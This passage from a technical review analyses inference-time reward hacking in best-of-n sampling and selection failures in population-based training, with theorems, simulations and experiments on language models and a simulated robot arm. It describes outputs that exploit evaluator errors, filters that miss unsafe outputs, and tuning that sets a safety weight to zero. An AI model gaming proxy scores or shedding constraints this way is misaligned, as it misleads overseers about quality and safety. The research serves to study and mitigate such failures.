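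*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. The overestimate does not by itself make the choice bad. In the example above, the highest-scoring output is still the best guess. An error that adds the same amount to every score is also harmless because it leaves the ranking unchanged, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

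Whether quality keeps rising depends on how common very large errors are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) worked out the limits for large $n$ in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that quality has a maximum and that errors are independent of quality. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches that maximum. With Laplace errors, which become rarer by a constant factor with each extra point, it levels off somewhere above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common, it eventually falls back to the quality of a random output.

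To see why, suppose half of all outputs are correct and worth 1 point, half are wrong and worth 0, and the evaluator adds a random error. The table gives the probability that an output with a given score is correct. The heavy-tailed errors follow a Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, and all three distributions have a scale of 1.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
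|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

To score 100, a wrong output needs an error of 100 and a correct one needs an error of 99. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 100 is vastly less likely than an error of 99. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, the two are almost equally likely, so the score barely helps distinguish correct outputs from wrong ones. Scores above 10 are also not very rare under that distribution, occurring in about one output in 800.

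Gui and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with up to 512 outputs. Quality eventually fell in 24 of their 54 main conditions and rose throughout in 20. The other 10 levelled off or gave unclear results. Quality fell in all of the clearest heavy-tailed cases. It did not fall for a $t$ distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is technically heavy-tailed, because the decline would begin beyond 512 outputs. Quality that is still rising at the largest $n$ tested can therefore fall at larger $n$.

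Errors that depend on output quality can be worse. If the evaluator's errors vary most for the worst outputs, best-of-$n$ can do worse than random selection, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where this happened, the evaluator's ranking accuracy over all outputs was still 83%. Constraint checks may well have such errors, because the evaluator is likely to misjudge outputs that break the rule in unfamiliar ways.

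### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which a larger $n$ lowers true quality while the proxy score and the divergence continue to rise. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$ of the proxy score, the winner's expected quality is

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

and the threshold is where $V(n)$ stops rising and starts to fall.

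Suppose an output's quality equals its score percentile, except that the top 1% of outputs by score are worthless. A single random output then has an average quality of 0.49. With best-of-$n$, the average peaks at 0.81 when $n$ is 9 or 10 and drops to 0.36 when $n$ is 100. Once $n$ reaches 69, best-of-$n$ does worse than taking the first output. If only the top 0.1% are worthless, the peak moves to an $n$ of about 31. Making the flaw ten times rarer raises the best $n$ only about threefold, because the gains from further selection are also small by then.

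Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as $n$ grows: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call their theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", where reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy at the expense of true quality. But the theorem describes the shape of the quality curve and does not prove that every imperfect evaluator causes a decline.

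The theorem's further claim, that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality, is too broad. Suppose that when outputs are ranked by an evaluator's score, the bottom half are bad, the next 40% good, the next 9.99% bad, and the top 0.01% good. The top-scoring output is then good 40% of the time at $n = 1$, 60% at 3, 1% at 50, and almost always at 100,000, so the curve turns twice. Gui and colleagues proved a safer version, in which the best-of-$n$ curve has no more turns than the underlying quality curve $q(u)$. If $q(u)$ has a single peak, a developer can stop increasing $n$ at the first decline, but otherwise a second rise might follow.

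Finding the threshold requires some measurements of true quality. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores and solves for the $n$ at which true quality peaks. They tested it on outputs from small language models, using "true" scores from a larger reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. In some runs quality rose and then fell, and the procedure found the peak. In others the proxy was misleading from the start, and the best choice was not to select.

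### A filter followed by a maximum

When a developer filters outputs before taking the highest score, the risk comes from the unsafe outputs that the filter misses.

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are unsafe, and a filter catches nine-tenths of those and passes every safe output. The missed outputs then make up 0.2% of everything produced, and about 0.204% of what passes. If every miss outscores every safe output, the winner is safe only when there are no misses at all among the $n$ passing outputs. The probability that the winner is a miss is therefore

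$$1 - (1 - 0.00204)^n$$

which is 2% for 10 passing outputs, 18% for 100 and 87% for 1,000. Without the filter, the winner would already be unsafe 87% of the time at $n = 100$. Catching 90% of unsafe outputs therefore gains a factor of ten in $n$, and a developer who increases $n$ tenfold because the filter seems to work loses the whole benefit.

To keep the risk below 1%, the developer could choose among at most four passing outputs. With 100 outputs, the filter would need to catch about 99.5% of the unsafe ones.

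If the misses instead score like the other outputs, the winner is a miss 0.2% of the time at any $n$, because selecting on the score does not change their share. If scores are normally distributed and the misses average one standard deviation higher, the winner is a miss about 1.7% of the time among 100 outputs and 3.3% among 1,000. Predicting the risk therefore requires scoring the misses to see where they rank, as well as measuring the filter's miss rate.

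The calculation assumes that misses are equally common for every prompt. If they occur on only one prompt in 100, but make up 20% of the passing outputs there, the average is still 0.2%. Best-of-100 would then return a miss almost every time on those prompts and never on the others, so the overall miss rate would be about 1% instead of 18%.

### Selecting less sharply

If the top score is the least trustworthy one, a developer can generate many outputs without always taking the highest. Soft best-of-$n$, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, picks output $i$ with probability

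$$\frac{e^{s_i/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{s_j/\lambda}}$$

where $s_i$ is its score and $\lambda$ is a setting called the temperature. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the three outputs have probabilities of 72%, 27% and 1%. A temperature near zero gives ordinary best-of-$n$, and a very high one gives a random choice.

As $n$ grows, soft best-of-$n$ approaches a fixed target distribution, which multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{s/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. No other distribution with the same divergence from the model has a higher average proxy score. For scores between 0 and 1, the divergence of soft best-of-$n$ from the target is at most $\sinh^2(1/2\lambda)/n$. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 with about 140 outputs at a temperature of 0.5, and with about 550,000 at a temperature of 0.1.

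Because the target is fixed, the risk in the filter example levels off as $n$ grows. If every safe output scores 0.5 and every miss scores 1, soft best-of-$n$ at a temperature of 0.2 returns a miss at most 2.4% of the time for any $n$. At a temperature of 0.1, the maximum is 23%, so a poorly chosen temperature can still leave a large risk.

Regularised best-of-$n$ limits how much selection can favour any output. The easiest version to implement, from Sriraman and Block (2026), *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, generates $n$ outputs and returns a random one from the top $1/M$ of them. Selection then can't make any output more than about $M$ times as likely, whatever $n$ is.

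With 1,000 passing outputs and $M = 10$, this method returns a miss about 2% of the time in the filter example, compared with 87% for choosing the highest-scoring one. The risk is the same as for best-of-10, and the average score is slightly higher, at 1.76 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.54. But this gain requires 100 times as many outputs, so a developer who only wants to limit the risk has little reason to generate more than ten.

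Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use a different limit. Their method ignores outputs below a cutoff score and picks among the others with probability proportional to how far they exceed it. An output twice as far above the cutoff is therefore only twice as likely to be picked, whereas under soft best-of-$n$ the likelihood grows exponentially with the score. They call the method pessimistic because it treats rare outputs with very high scores as probable errors.

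### Is plain best-of-n already optimal?

Huang and colleagues proved that plain best-of-$n$ can be worse than their regularised method even with the best possible $n$. Their bound on the loss has one part that shrinks as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good output, and another that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the evaluator's typical error on the model's ordinary outputs. With the best $n$, the loss is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the regularised method achieves order $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 would mean a loss of 0.01 for best-of-$n$ and 0.001 for the regularised method.

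Sriraman and Block reached the opposite conclusion. They proved that no method can beat a well-tuned best-of-$n$ by more than a logarithmic factor, and that the method of Huang and colleagues can do much worse. The two results are compatible because they use different measures of success and evaluator error. Huang and colleagues used the average true quality of the chosen output, and measured the evaluator's error in points. Sriraman and Block used the win rate, which is how often the chosen output is better than an ordinary one, and measured how often the evaluator orders a pair wrongly.

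The difference between win rate and average quality matters most for rare outputs of extreme quality. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and a disastrous one as one loss each, while an average also reflects how bad each one is. Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is more realistic, since people usually train and test reward models on pairs of answers and nobody observes true quality as a number. Their argument is a good one for chat or creative writing, but the average seems more appropriate for safety constraints, because a leaked password does far more harm than an awkward sentence.

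Both sides agree that when answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent and a well-tuned best-of-$n$ is close to optimal under both. They also find that too large an $n$ does harm. The main practical difficulty is choosing $n$, because the best value depends on errors that the developer cannot see and, as Huang and colleagues add, may differ from prompt to prompt. Regularised methods also have settings that need tuning, but with these methods extra outputs cannot make the guarantee worse.

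### Experiments with language models

Several experiments have measured how often quality declines. Huang and colleagues generated 8,192 outputs per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and used four reward models to select the highest-scoring ones on three sets of questions. Best-of-$n$ was more accurate than a single output in 10 of the 12 combinations of reward model and question set. Accuracy fell by 5.6% in each of the other two, which both used the smallest reward model, OASST. On grade-school mathematics, the regularised method turned that drop into a gain of 0.9%, but with the largest reward model it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% gain from plain best-of-$n$.

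Huang and colleagues compared the regularised method at its best setting with plain best-of-$n$ at a fixed $n$ of 8,192, which favours the regularised method. Plain best-of-$n$ would have avoided some of the losses with a better-chosen $n$.

#### Looking only at the top scores

In October 2026, Gui and colleagues tested a way to predict which evaluators would fail. Their measure, tail calibration, compares the accuracy of the highest-scoring outputs with the accuracy of all outputs. If the highest-scoring outputs are less accurate, a large $n$ is likely to do harm. Ordinary tests of reward models average over all outputs, but at $n = 64$ about half of the selected outputs come from the top 1% by score.

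They used public data with 32 outputs per question on five tasks, scored by 13 reward models, giving 65 combinations of task and model. In six of them, the highest-scoring eighth of outputs was less accurate than average. All six were on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. In one case, accuracy peaked at $n = 2$ and fell by 5.9 percentage points by $n = 32$. With three other reward models, accuracy fell from the first extra output onwards, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

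Gui and colleagues then used half of the data to choose a maximum $n$ for each combination and tested it on the other half. Where tail calibration did not predict a failure, they left $n$ at 32. The limits raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six bad combinations, but by only 0.85 points on average over all 65. Soft best-of-$n$ did almost as well, with gains of 9.2 and 0.68 points. Tail calibration was not clearly better at predicting failures than the evaluator's overall ranking accuracy, but it also shows the $n$ at which failures begin.

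A separate test on competition mathematics used 256 answers per problem. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the declines in accuracy was large enough to rule out chance. When one reward model was given only the answers, the best $n$ fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6 points between $n = 4$ and $n = 256$. This decline did not clearly recur when a placeholder replaced the question, so the changed input format, rather than the missing information, may have caused it.

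#### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, published a different kind of pessimistic selection in April 2026. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical outputs. When the small network predicts badly, the output is probably unlike anything in its training data, and the reward model's score is less reliable. The method, which they call caution, subtracts the prediction error from the score:

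$$\text{cautious score} = \text{proxy score} - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and best-of-$n$ selects the output with the highest cautious score. The experiment used another small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with the OASST reward model and up to 512 outputs per question. The small network was trained only on outputs for grade-school problems from GSM8K, so the other two sets test whether it works on unfamiliar material. Each cell shows the highest accuracy at any $n$, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

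| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution reduced the decline on all three sets but did not eliminate it. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical output gave the best results. This reflects the reward model's poor performance there more than the strength of the penalty. The method also depends on details that are hard to guess in advance. Small networks with a larger prediction error worked better than more accurate ones, apparently because the accurate ones also predicted unusual outputs well.

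Some of the improvement may come from format. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model scored a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format above a short, correct one that followed it, and caution reversed the ranking. Caution would give less protection against violations that look ordinary, which are also the ones a filter is most likely to miss.

The frequent declines here are compatible with the rare ones in the October study. Yu and colleagues used small reward models and up to 512 outputs, whereas Gui and colleagues had only 32 outputs per question in their largest data set. Some of Gui and colleagues' 59 other combinations might fail at a larger $n$.

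### Robots that score safety and progress

All of these language-model experiments measured accuracy or preference, without a separate constraint. Khattar, Liu and colleagues came closer to constrained search in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026). Their simulated robot arm had to move objects without hitting obstacles or simulated human hands, and without grasping things in forbidden ways.

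A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed $n$ short action sequences. An evaluator simulated each sequence, scored it for safety and for task progress, and averaged the two scores. The robot followed the sequence with the highest average for five control steps and then chose again, for up to 200 steps. Averaging the scores is a static penalty, because enough progress can outweigh a predicted violation.

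The researchers could also give the evaluator known faults. One version added errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, and two others simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly. They ran 60 tasks ten times each.

| Evaluator | $n$ | Task completed safely | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect simulation | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
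| Position errors | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Overall, the faults removed much of the benefit of selection, but the robot was still at least as safe as with no selection. With position errors, the selected actions' predicted scores were far too high, averaging 0.190, while the actions scored only 0.020 in the accurate simulation.

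Performance did get worse on some groups of tasks as $n$ grew. On the hardest tasks near human hands, when the simulation made the arm too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at $n = 30$ to 70% at $n = 75$, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Additional runs showed a similar decline, from 77% to 64%. Khattar and colleagues picked these groups after seeing the results, so the results show that a decline can happen but not how often. The average predicted score also fell in this group, so this is not a clear case of the proxy rising while quality drops.

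#### Violations that a filter cannot catch

An evaluator can choose an unsafe action because it predicts the violation and accepts it for the sake of progress, or because it fails to predict the violation. Filtering out candidates with predicted violations prevents only the first kind of mistake. To isolate the second, Khattar and colleagues applied this filter to saved decisions from runs with position errors, then chose the remaining candidate with the most progress.

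The number of decisions with an unsafe winner rose by 70%, from 95 at $n = 5$ to 161 at $n = 75$. In the earlier example, where misses outscore everything, the same change in $n$ would raise the risk about fourteenfold, from 1% to 14%. If misses scored no better than safe actions, the number of unsafe winners would not change with $n$. The robot's missed violations therefore seem to have scored modestly better than its safe actions.

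Even this increase may be partly an artefact. At $n = 5$, the filter rejected all five candidates in 268 decisions, and Khattar and colleagues excluded these decisions from the count. At $n = 75$, at least one candidate always passed, so the count included them. These decisions were probably among the most dangerous and could account for some of the 66 additional unsafe choices. Runs with the other two faults used the averaged score without a filter, so they do not have this problem, and their missed violations also rose, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

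#### Attempts to reduce the damage

Soft best-of-$n$ helped somewhat at $n = 75$. With the best temperature for each fault, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% for the weak arm, from 47.8% to 52.2% for the strong arm, and from 44.5% to 45.8% for position errors. Violations fell in all three cases. But with 600 runs per setting, a difference of four points could be due to chance. Two of the completion rates are also higher than the 49.8% for the perfect simulation, which suggests either luck or that the scores, which cover only the next five steps, predict task completion imperfectly.

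Reweighting the safety and progress scores gave mixed results. It restored safe completion to 86% on the hardest tasks near human hands, but made both safety and completion worse overall for the weak arm. For position errors, the fitting procedure set the weight on safety to zero, apparently because the predicted safety scores had become so unreliable that ignoring them gave a better average in the accurate simulation. Violations then rose from 8.5% to 9.2% of runs. A developer who tunes a constraint's weight only for average performance could unintentionally remove the constraint this way.

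### What carries over from evolutionary search

Two predictions from evolutionary search apply directly to best-of-$n$. The first is that winners' scores overstate their quality, which the robot experiment measured and the other experiments support. The second is that winners gather near limits and where the check is wrong. For example, suppose an evaluator prefers longer answers, the limit is 500 words, and the model's answers are spread evenly over all lengths up to that limit. On average, a single answer leaves 250 words unused, the best of 16 leaves 29, and the best of 100 leaves 5. None of the experiments recorded how close winners came to a limit, however, so the evidence covers errors in the check much better than it covers gathering near limits.

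Other predictions require inheritance, which best-of-$n$ sampling lacks. Its candidates have no descendants, so no lineage can take over the population. The step size cannot collapse because there is no step size, and each output comes from the same unchanged model. An output that passes a noisy check by luck is selected only once, whereas an elitist search may keep it indefinitely. However, Wahi notes that a revised prompt can carry an exploit from one best-of-$n$ call to the next.

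The robot is a partial exception because its model does not change between decisions, but the positions of the objects do, so a bad choice can affect the next one. A run of 200 steps contains up to 40 choices. If each choice had an independent 0.2% chance of being unsafe, about 8% of runs with 40 choices would include at least one unsafe choice.

Developers can also add inheritance by training a model on the winners. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-$n$ outputs to further train its language model Llama 2. If some winners exploit the evaluator, the trained model may produce such outputs more often, so the next round of selection would start with more of them.

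## Experiments with population-based training

In population-based training (PBT), unlike in best-of-$n$, networks inherit from one another. A weak network copies the weights of a stronger one, which may be the result of days of training, so the effects of a lucky or short-sighted choice stay in the population. Researchers have tried PBT on games, simulated robots, image classification, translation and language models. Several measured how its selection goes wrong, but hardly any of the experiments included a constraint.

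### One round of copying

Each network in the population trains for a set number of steps, and the algorithm then compares its score with those of other networks. If the score is too low, the algorithm replaces the network's weights and settings with those of a stronger one. Jaderberg and colleagues then usually multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training continues.

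In the translation experiment, members of the population trained for 400,000 steps, with their scores compared every 2,000 steps, which allows up to 200 rounds. Multiplying a learning rate by 0.8 ten times reduces it to about a tenth, so PBT can produce a schedule that changes during training instead of a single best value.

Under truncation selection, each member of the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a population of 40, the weakest 8 copy from the strongest 8, and the middle 24 continue training. If scores are normally distributed, the top fifth average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom fifth 1.40 below it, so each copy gains 2.80 standard deviations on average. Because a fifth of the members copy, the population mean rises by 0.56 standard deviations, and the standard deviation falls to 0.83 of its former value. If all 40 members started separately,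 8 lineages end and 32 remain. A lost lineage cannot return because PBT never adds new networks.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tried tournaments, in which each member picks another at random and copies it if its score is higher. The mean again rises by 0.56 and the spread again shrinks to 0.83. But half of the members copy another, compared with a fifth under truncation, and about 37% of lineages end in the first round. Two selection rules can therefore have the same effect on the mean and spread of scores but eliminate lineages at different rates. In an experiment on image generation, quality scores reached 6.80 with truncation and 6.77 with tournaments, against 6.38 without PBT. The difference between the two rules on this one task is too small to show whether keeping more lineages matters.

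### Small populations and lost ancestors

The 2017 experiments included training a game-playing agent on four Atari games, with three runs for each population size. The table shows how much PBT changed the best member's score compared with the same number of networks trained without copying.

| Game | 10 members | 20 members | 80 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | −13% | +49% | +47% |
| Gravitar | +4% | +8% | +26% |
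| Ms. Pac-Man | −2% | +8% | +38% |
| Enduro | +7% | +18% | +6% |

With a population of ten, PBT helped little or not at all, and its results on three of the games varied more from run to run. In the two cases where PBT did worse, the difference was within the spread of the runs, so it may not have done any harm. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute the weak results to greedy selection, which can get stuck when a population is too small to stay diverse. They found that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains.

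They also drew family trees for an image-generation run and an Atari run. In both, every final member descended from the same initial network, although some other branches had survived for a long time. This outcome is nearly inevitable. The image-generation run had 45 members and up to 200 rounds. Even if rankings were random, truncation would leave only one founder's descendants in such a population after about 140 rounds on average. A founder with a lasting advantage could take over in about ten rounds. The speed of the takeover is therefore more informative than the fact that it happened. Descendants of one founder are also not necessarily near-copies, because they continue training separately with different settings.

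### Why quick gains win

PBT selects settings by the score they produce at the next comparison. This is a poor guide for the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. A high rate makes fast progress but keeps overshooting. Lowering it slows this progress but improves the score at once, because the network overshoots less.

Suppose a network's error has two parts. The first is error that training has not yet removed, which starts at 40 points and halves every 10 rounds at a high learning rate but every 100 rounds at a low one. The second comes from overshooting and adds 20 points at the high rate and 2 at the low rate. After one round, the high-rate network has an error of 57 and the low-rate network 42. The high-rate network pulls ahead only in round 11. By round 50 its error is 21, compared with 30 for the low-rate network, and lowering its learning rate at that point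 would cut its error to 3. But a PBT run that compares scores every round would probably have overwritten the high-rate network in the first few rounds.

Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, compared PBT with a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a standard image-classification task. PBT lowered the learning rate early, and networks trained on the schedules it found reached 71.7% accuracy, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

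Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, found a similar reversal with simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. They trained populations of 32 and repeated each experiment with seven random seeds. After 50 million steps, PBT beat or came close to random search (the same networks without copying) on four of five tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind random search on four of the five.

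| Task | Random search | PBT | Multiple-frequencies PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

On Walker2D, PBT gained only 48 points in the last 950 million steps, while random search more than doubled its score.

Doulazmi and colleagues distinguish two causes of poor performance in PBT. In hyperparameter collapse, hyperparameters that bring quick gains displace the others. In diversity collapse, repeated copying leaves too few different networks, regardless of their hyperparameters. To isolate diversity collapse, they fixed the hyperparameters and allowed PBT only to copy weights. It still did worse than 32 independent networks on some tasks, so copying alone can hurt performance. On HalfCheetah and Walker2D, copying alone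 helped, but PBT did worse when it also tuned the hyperparameters.

### Giving slow starters more time

The obvious remedy is to compare networks less often. When Doulazmi and colleagues tried longer intervals between comparisons, most of these versions of PBT beat random search in the long run. However, the best interval differed between tasks, and comparing less often leaves poor networks running for longer.

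The paper's own method uses four groups of eight networks, which compare scores every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps respectively. If a network from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group copies its weights and settings. If the network from the faster group wins, the slower group copies only its weights, because its settings may help only in the short term. This method had the best result on all five tasks. The experiments tuned only two settings, both chosen because they are prone to collapse, so the advantage may be smaller with other settings.

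FIRE PBT, Dalibard and Jaderberg's method, tries to predict which networks will do well later. In one group, networks are selected by their current score. For the next group, a separate evaluator network copies a member's weights, trains them with the first group's settings, and records how quickly the score improves. The high-rate network in the example above would do well on this test because its error falls sharply when the rate drops. The method assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, its schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, recovering almost all the accuracy that PBT had lost. This only matches the hand-tuned schedule, and a search with 50 networks uses about 50 times as much compute as one training run. The method is therefore most useful where nobody knows a good schedule.

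*Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) describes an algorithm that restarts the search during the run, including both settings and weights. The algorithm keeps a record across restarts of how much performance changed under each setting.

#### Language models

In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026), Xu, Petrenko and colleagues applied PBT to reinforcement learning in which language models are rewarded for answers that a program can verify. They used only eight learners, fewer than would be advisable given the 2017 results, but made copying rarer. A learner in the bottom quarter changes its settings if its gap to the best learner exceeds a threshold, and copies another learner's weights only if the gap exceeds a larger one.

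The thresholds also guard against noise. The validation set for Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, had 229 problems, so at 77% accuracy a single pass has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on separate test puzzles for the average learner and for the learner with the best validation score.

| Method | Tuned start: average | Tuned start: best | Poor start: average | Poor start: best |
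|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 75.4% | 78.0% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| Copying only | 77.7% | 77.8% | 70.1% | 70.5% |
| Copying and changing settings | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |

PBT rescued training that had a poor start. When the start was well tuned, it raised the average score by 2.2 points but the best learner's score by only 0.1. A developer who needs one model would have done about as well by training eight independently and keeping the best. The average rose mainly because copying removed the weak learners, which also made the population more uniform. On the test, the learners with the best and worst validation scores were 5 points apart in the independent runs, 1.1 with PBT, and 0.2 when PBT copied learners without changing their settings.

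Good settings explain only part of PBT's benefit. On a second set of tasks, Xu and colleagues took the typical settings from the end of a PBT run and trained eight new learners with them. The new learners beat the original independent runs but not PBT.

### Keeping networks that make different mistakes

*Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) uses a technique called novelty pulsation to protect variety directly. Its version of PBT evolves the loss function, the formula that gradient descent minimises, along with other settings. Short-sighted selection is a particular danger here because a loss function that speeds up early learning may be bad for the final stages.

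Normally, the 20 highest-scoring networks in a population of 40 survive each generation. Under novelty selection, the algorithm keeps the 20 most novel of the 30 highest-scoring networks. Excluding the bottom ten stops a network from surviving merely because its mistakes are unusual. The algorithm measures novelty by recording which of 400 validation images each network classifies correctly and adding up its differences from the other networks. Two networks that each misclassify 40 images have the same accuracy, but they differ on no images if their mistakes are the same and on 80 if none overlap. The algorithm alternates every five generations between novelty selection, which preserves variety, and selection on score alone.

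On CIFAR-10, a small image-classification task, the method reached 92.8% accuracy, against 91.5% for ordinary PBT and 92.4% for a single network with a hand-made schedule. The method used novelty pulsation, but it also evolved loss functions, mixed settings from different parents and trained networks on the predictions of the best one. Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so their results cannot show how much novelty pulsation contributed.

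### Separate roles for loss and fitness

In PBT, gradient descent lowers the loss, while copying raises a separate selection score, or fitness. Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, built a mathematical theory on this division. In their model, the weights $\theta$ change quickly and the settings $h$ change slowly, through copying and mutation. They proved that the random behaviour of individual networks averages out in a very large population, which then follows a fixed equation.

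If training between copies is long enough, the weights settle into a stable distribution $\mu(\theta \mid h)$ for each setting. Only the distribution of settings, $\rho(h)$, still evolves:

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = K_\sigma * \left(\frac{e^{\bar F}\rho}{\int e^{\bar F}\rho \, dh}\right) - \rho$$

The fraction represents selection, which increases the share of settings with a high effective fitness $\bar F$. The operation $K_\sigma *$ spreads the copies out by random mutation, and the last term removes the members that they replace. The effective fitness of a setting depends on all the networks that it tends to produce:

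$$\bar F(h) = \log \int e^{F(\theta,h)}\,\mu(\theta \mid h)\,d\theta$$

The loss therefore determines which networks a setting produces, and the fitness determines which settings spread. In one example, the highest possible fitness is 1.2, but a setting shifts the point of lowest loss away from the point of highest fitness. With a shift of 0.5 in each of two directions, the fitness at the lowest loss is 0.7, and further training cannot raise it. In simulations with 100 networks, fitness jumped at each round of copying and then sank as gradient descent pulled the weights back towards the point of lowest loss.

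Effective fitness also increases with variability. If the networks from one setting have normally distributed fitness with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the setting's effective fitness is $m + s^2/2$. A mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 give 10.5, while a lower mean of 9.8 with a standard deviation of 1.5 gives 10.9. The second setting spreads because its luckiest networks are copied more often. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces the part of this luck that comes from measurement. When Borghi and colleagues trained 500 networks to balance a pole on a cart, averaging more episodes made the scores steadier and the population converged faster.

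They also proved that the average setting approaches the best one if there is a single best setting, the initial population covers it and selection is strong enough. Reducing the squared distance to 1% of its starting value takes at most about 5.3 replacements per member. But the theorem assumes that the population is unlimited, so no lineage dies out, and that weights have settled before each comparison, which removes most of the short-sightedness. It therefore doesn't justify stronger selection in a population of ten with frequent score comparisons.

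### Scores on data that selection did not use

Most of these experiments include a held-out test, and so far the gains have largely carried over to it. In Jaderberg and colleagues' translation experiment, PBT raised the validation score by 0.52 points and the test score by 0.35. For image generation, they selected models with one automatic measure of image quality and reported results from another, and the gains were about equal on both. On ImageNet, PBT's accuracy was 4.9 points lower on the test set than on the validation set, but the hand-tuned schedule had a similar gap of 4.5 points, so most of the drop came from the data.

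These results are evidence against ordinary overfitting, but they provide little evidence about constraint gaming, because the test measured nearly the same thing as the selection score. A network that exploited a flaw shared by the two measures would have scored well on both.

### Adding a limit

Limits on the settings themselves are easy to enforce. Borghi and colleagues move an out-of-range setting back to the nearest allowed value, which is a form of repair. Xu and colleagues do the same, and also compare learners at equal computing time, so a learner cannot win just by training longer.

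It is harder to limit what the trained network does, for instance its rate of unsafe answers or the cost of running it. A brief search found no PBT experiment with an explicit limit of this kind. The predictions below are drawn from evolutionary search, with some evidence from related methods.

#### Rejection

Suppose only 2 of 40 members meet a safety limit. If PBT allows copying only from feasible members, the 8 weakest must all copy those two. At 8 replacements a round, the whole population could descend from two networks after five rounds, before anyone knows whether either learns well. If PBT instead ranked the infeasible members by how far they exceed the limit, the six closest to it could serve as parents too. Copying only from feasible members would also stall early in training if the limit requires a skill that no member has learned yet.

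A strict limit may also favour networks that do very little. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images to act safely in simulated worlds, includes a version that allows no safety violations. Agents trained with two of the methods learned to stay passive, which kept them safe but earned almost no reward. They were trained individually, without PBT, but copying could spread such a solution through a population if it were the first to meet the limit.

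#### Penalties

Under truncation selection, a penalty matters only if it changes which members are near the top or bottom, so a fixed penalty would behave much like a rising one as scores converge. Early in training, when accuracy ranges from 20% to 60%, a 5-point penalty rarely decides who gets copied. Later, when all members are between 76% and 78%, the same penalty ranks every violator below every member that followed the rule. By then, every survivor may descend from a network that broke the rule.

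PBT could also tune a constraint away, as the fitting procedure did with the robot arm's safety weight. If the loss includes a safety or fairness term and PBT adjusts the term's weight but selects only on accuracy, lower weights should spread whenever the term reduces accuracy.

#### A second objective

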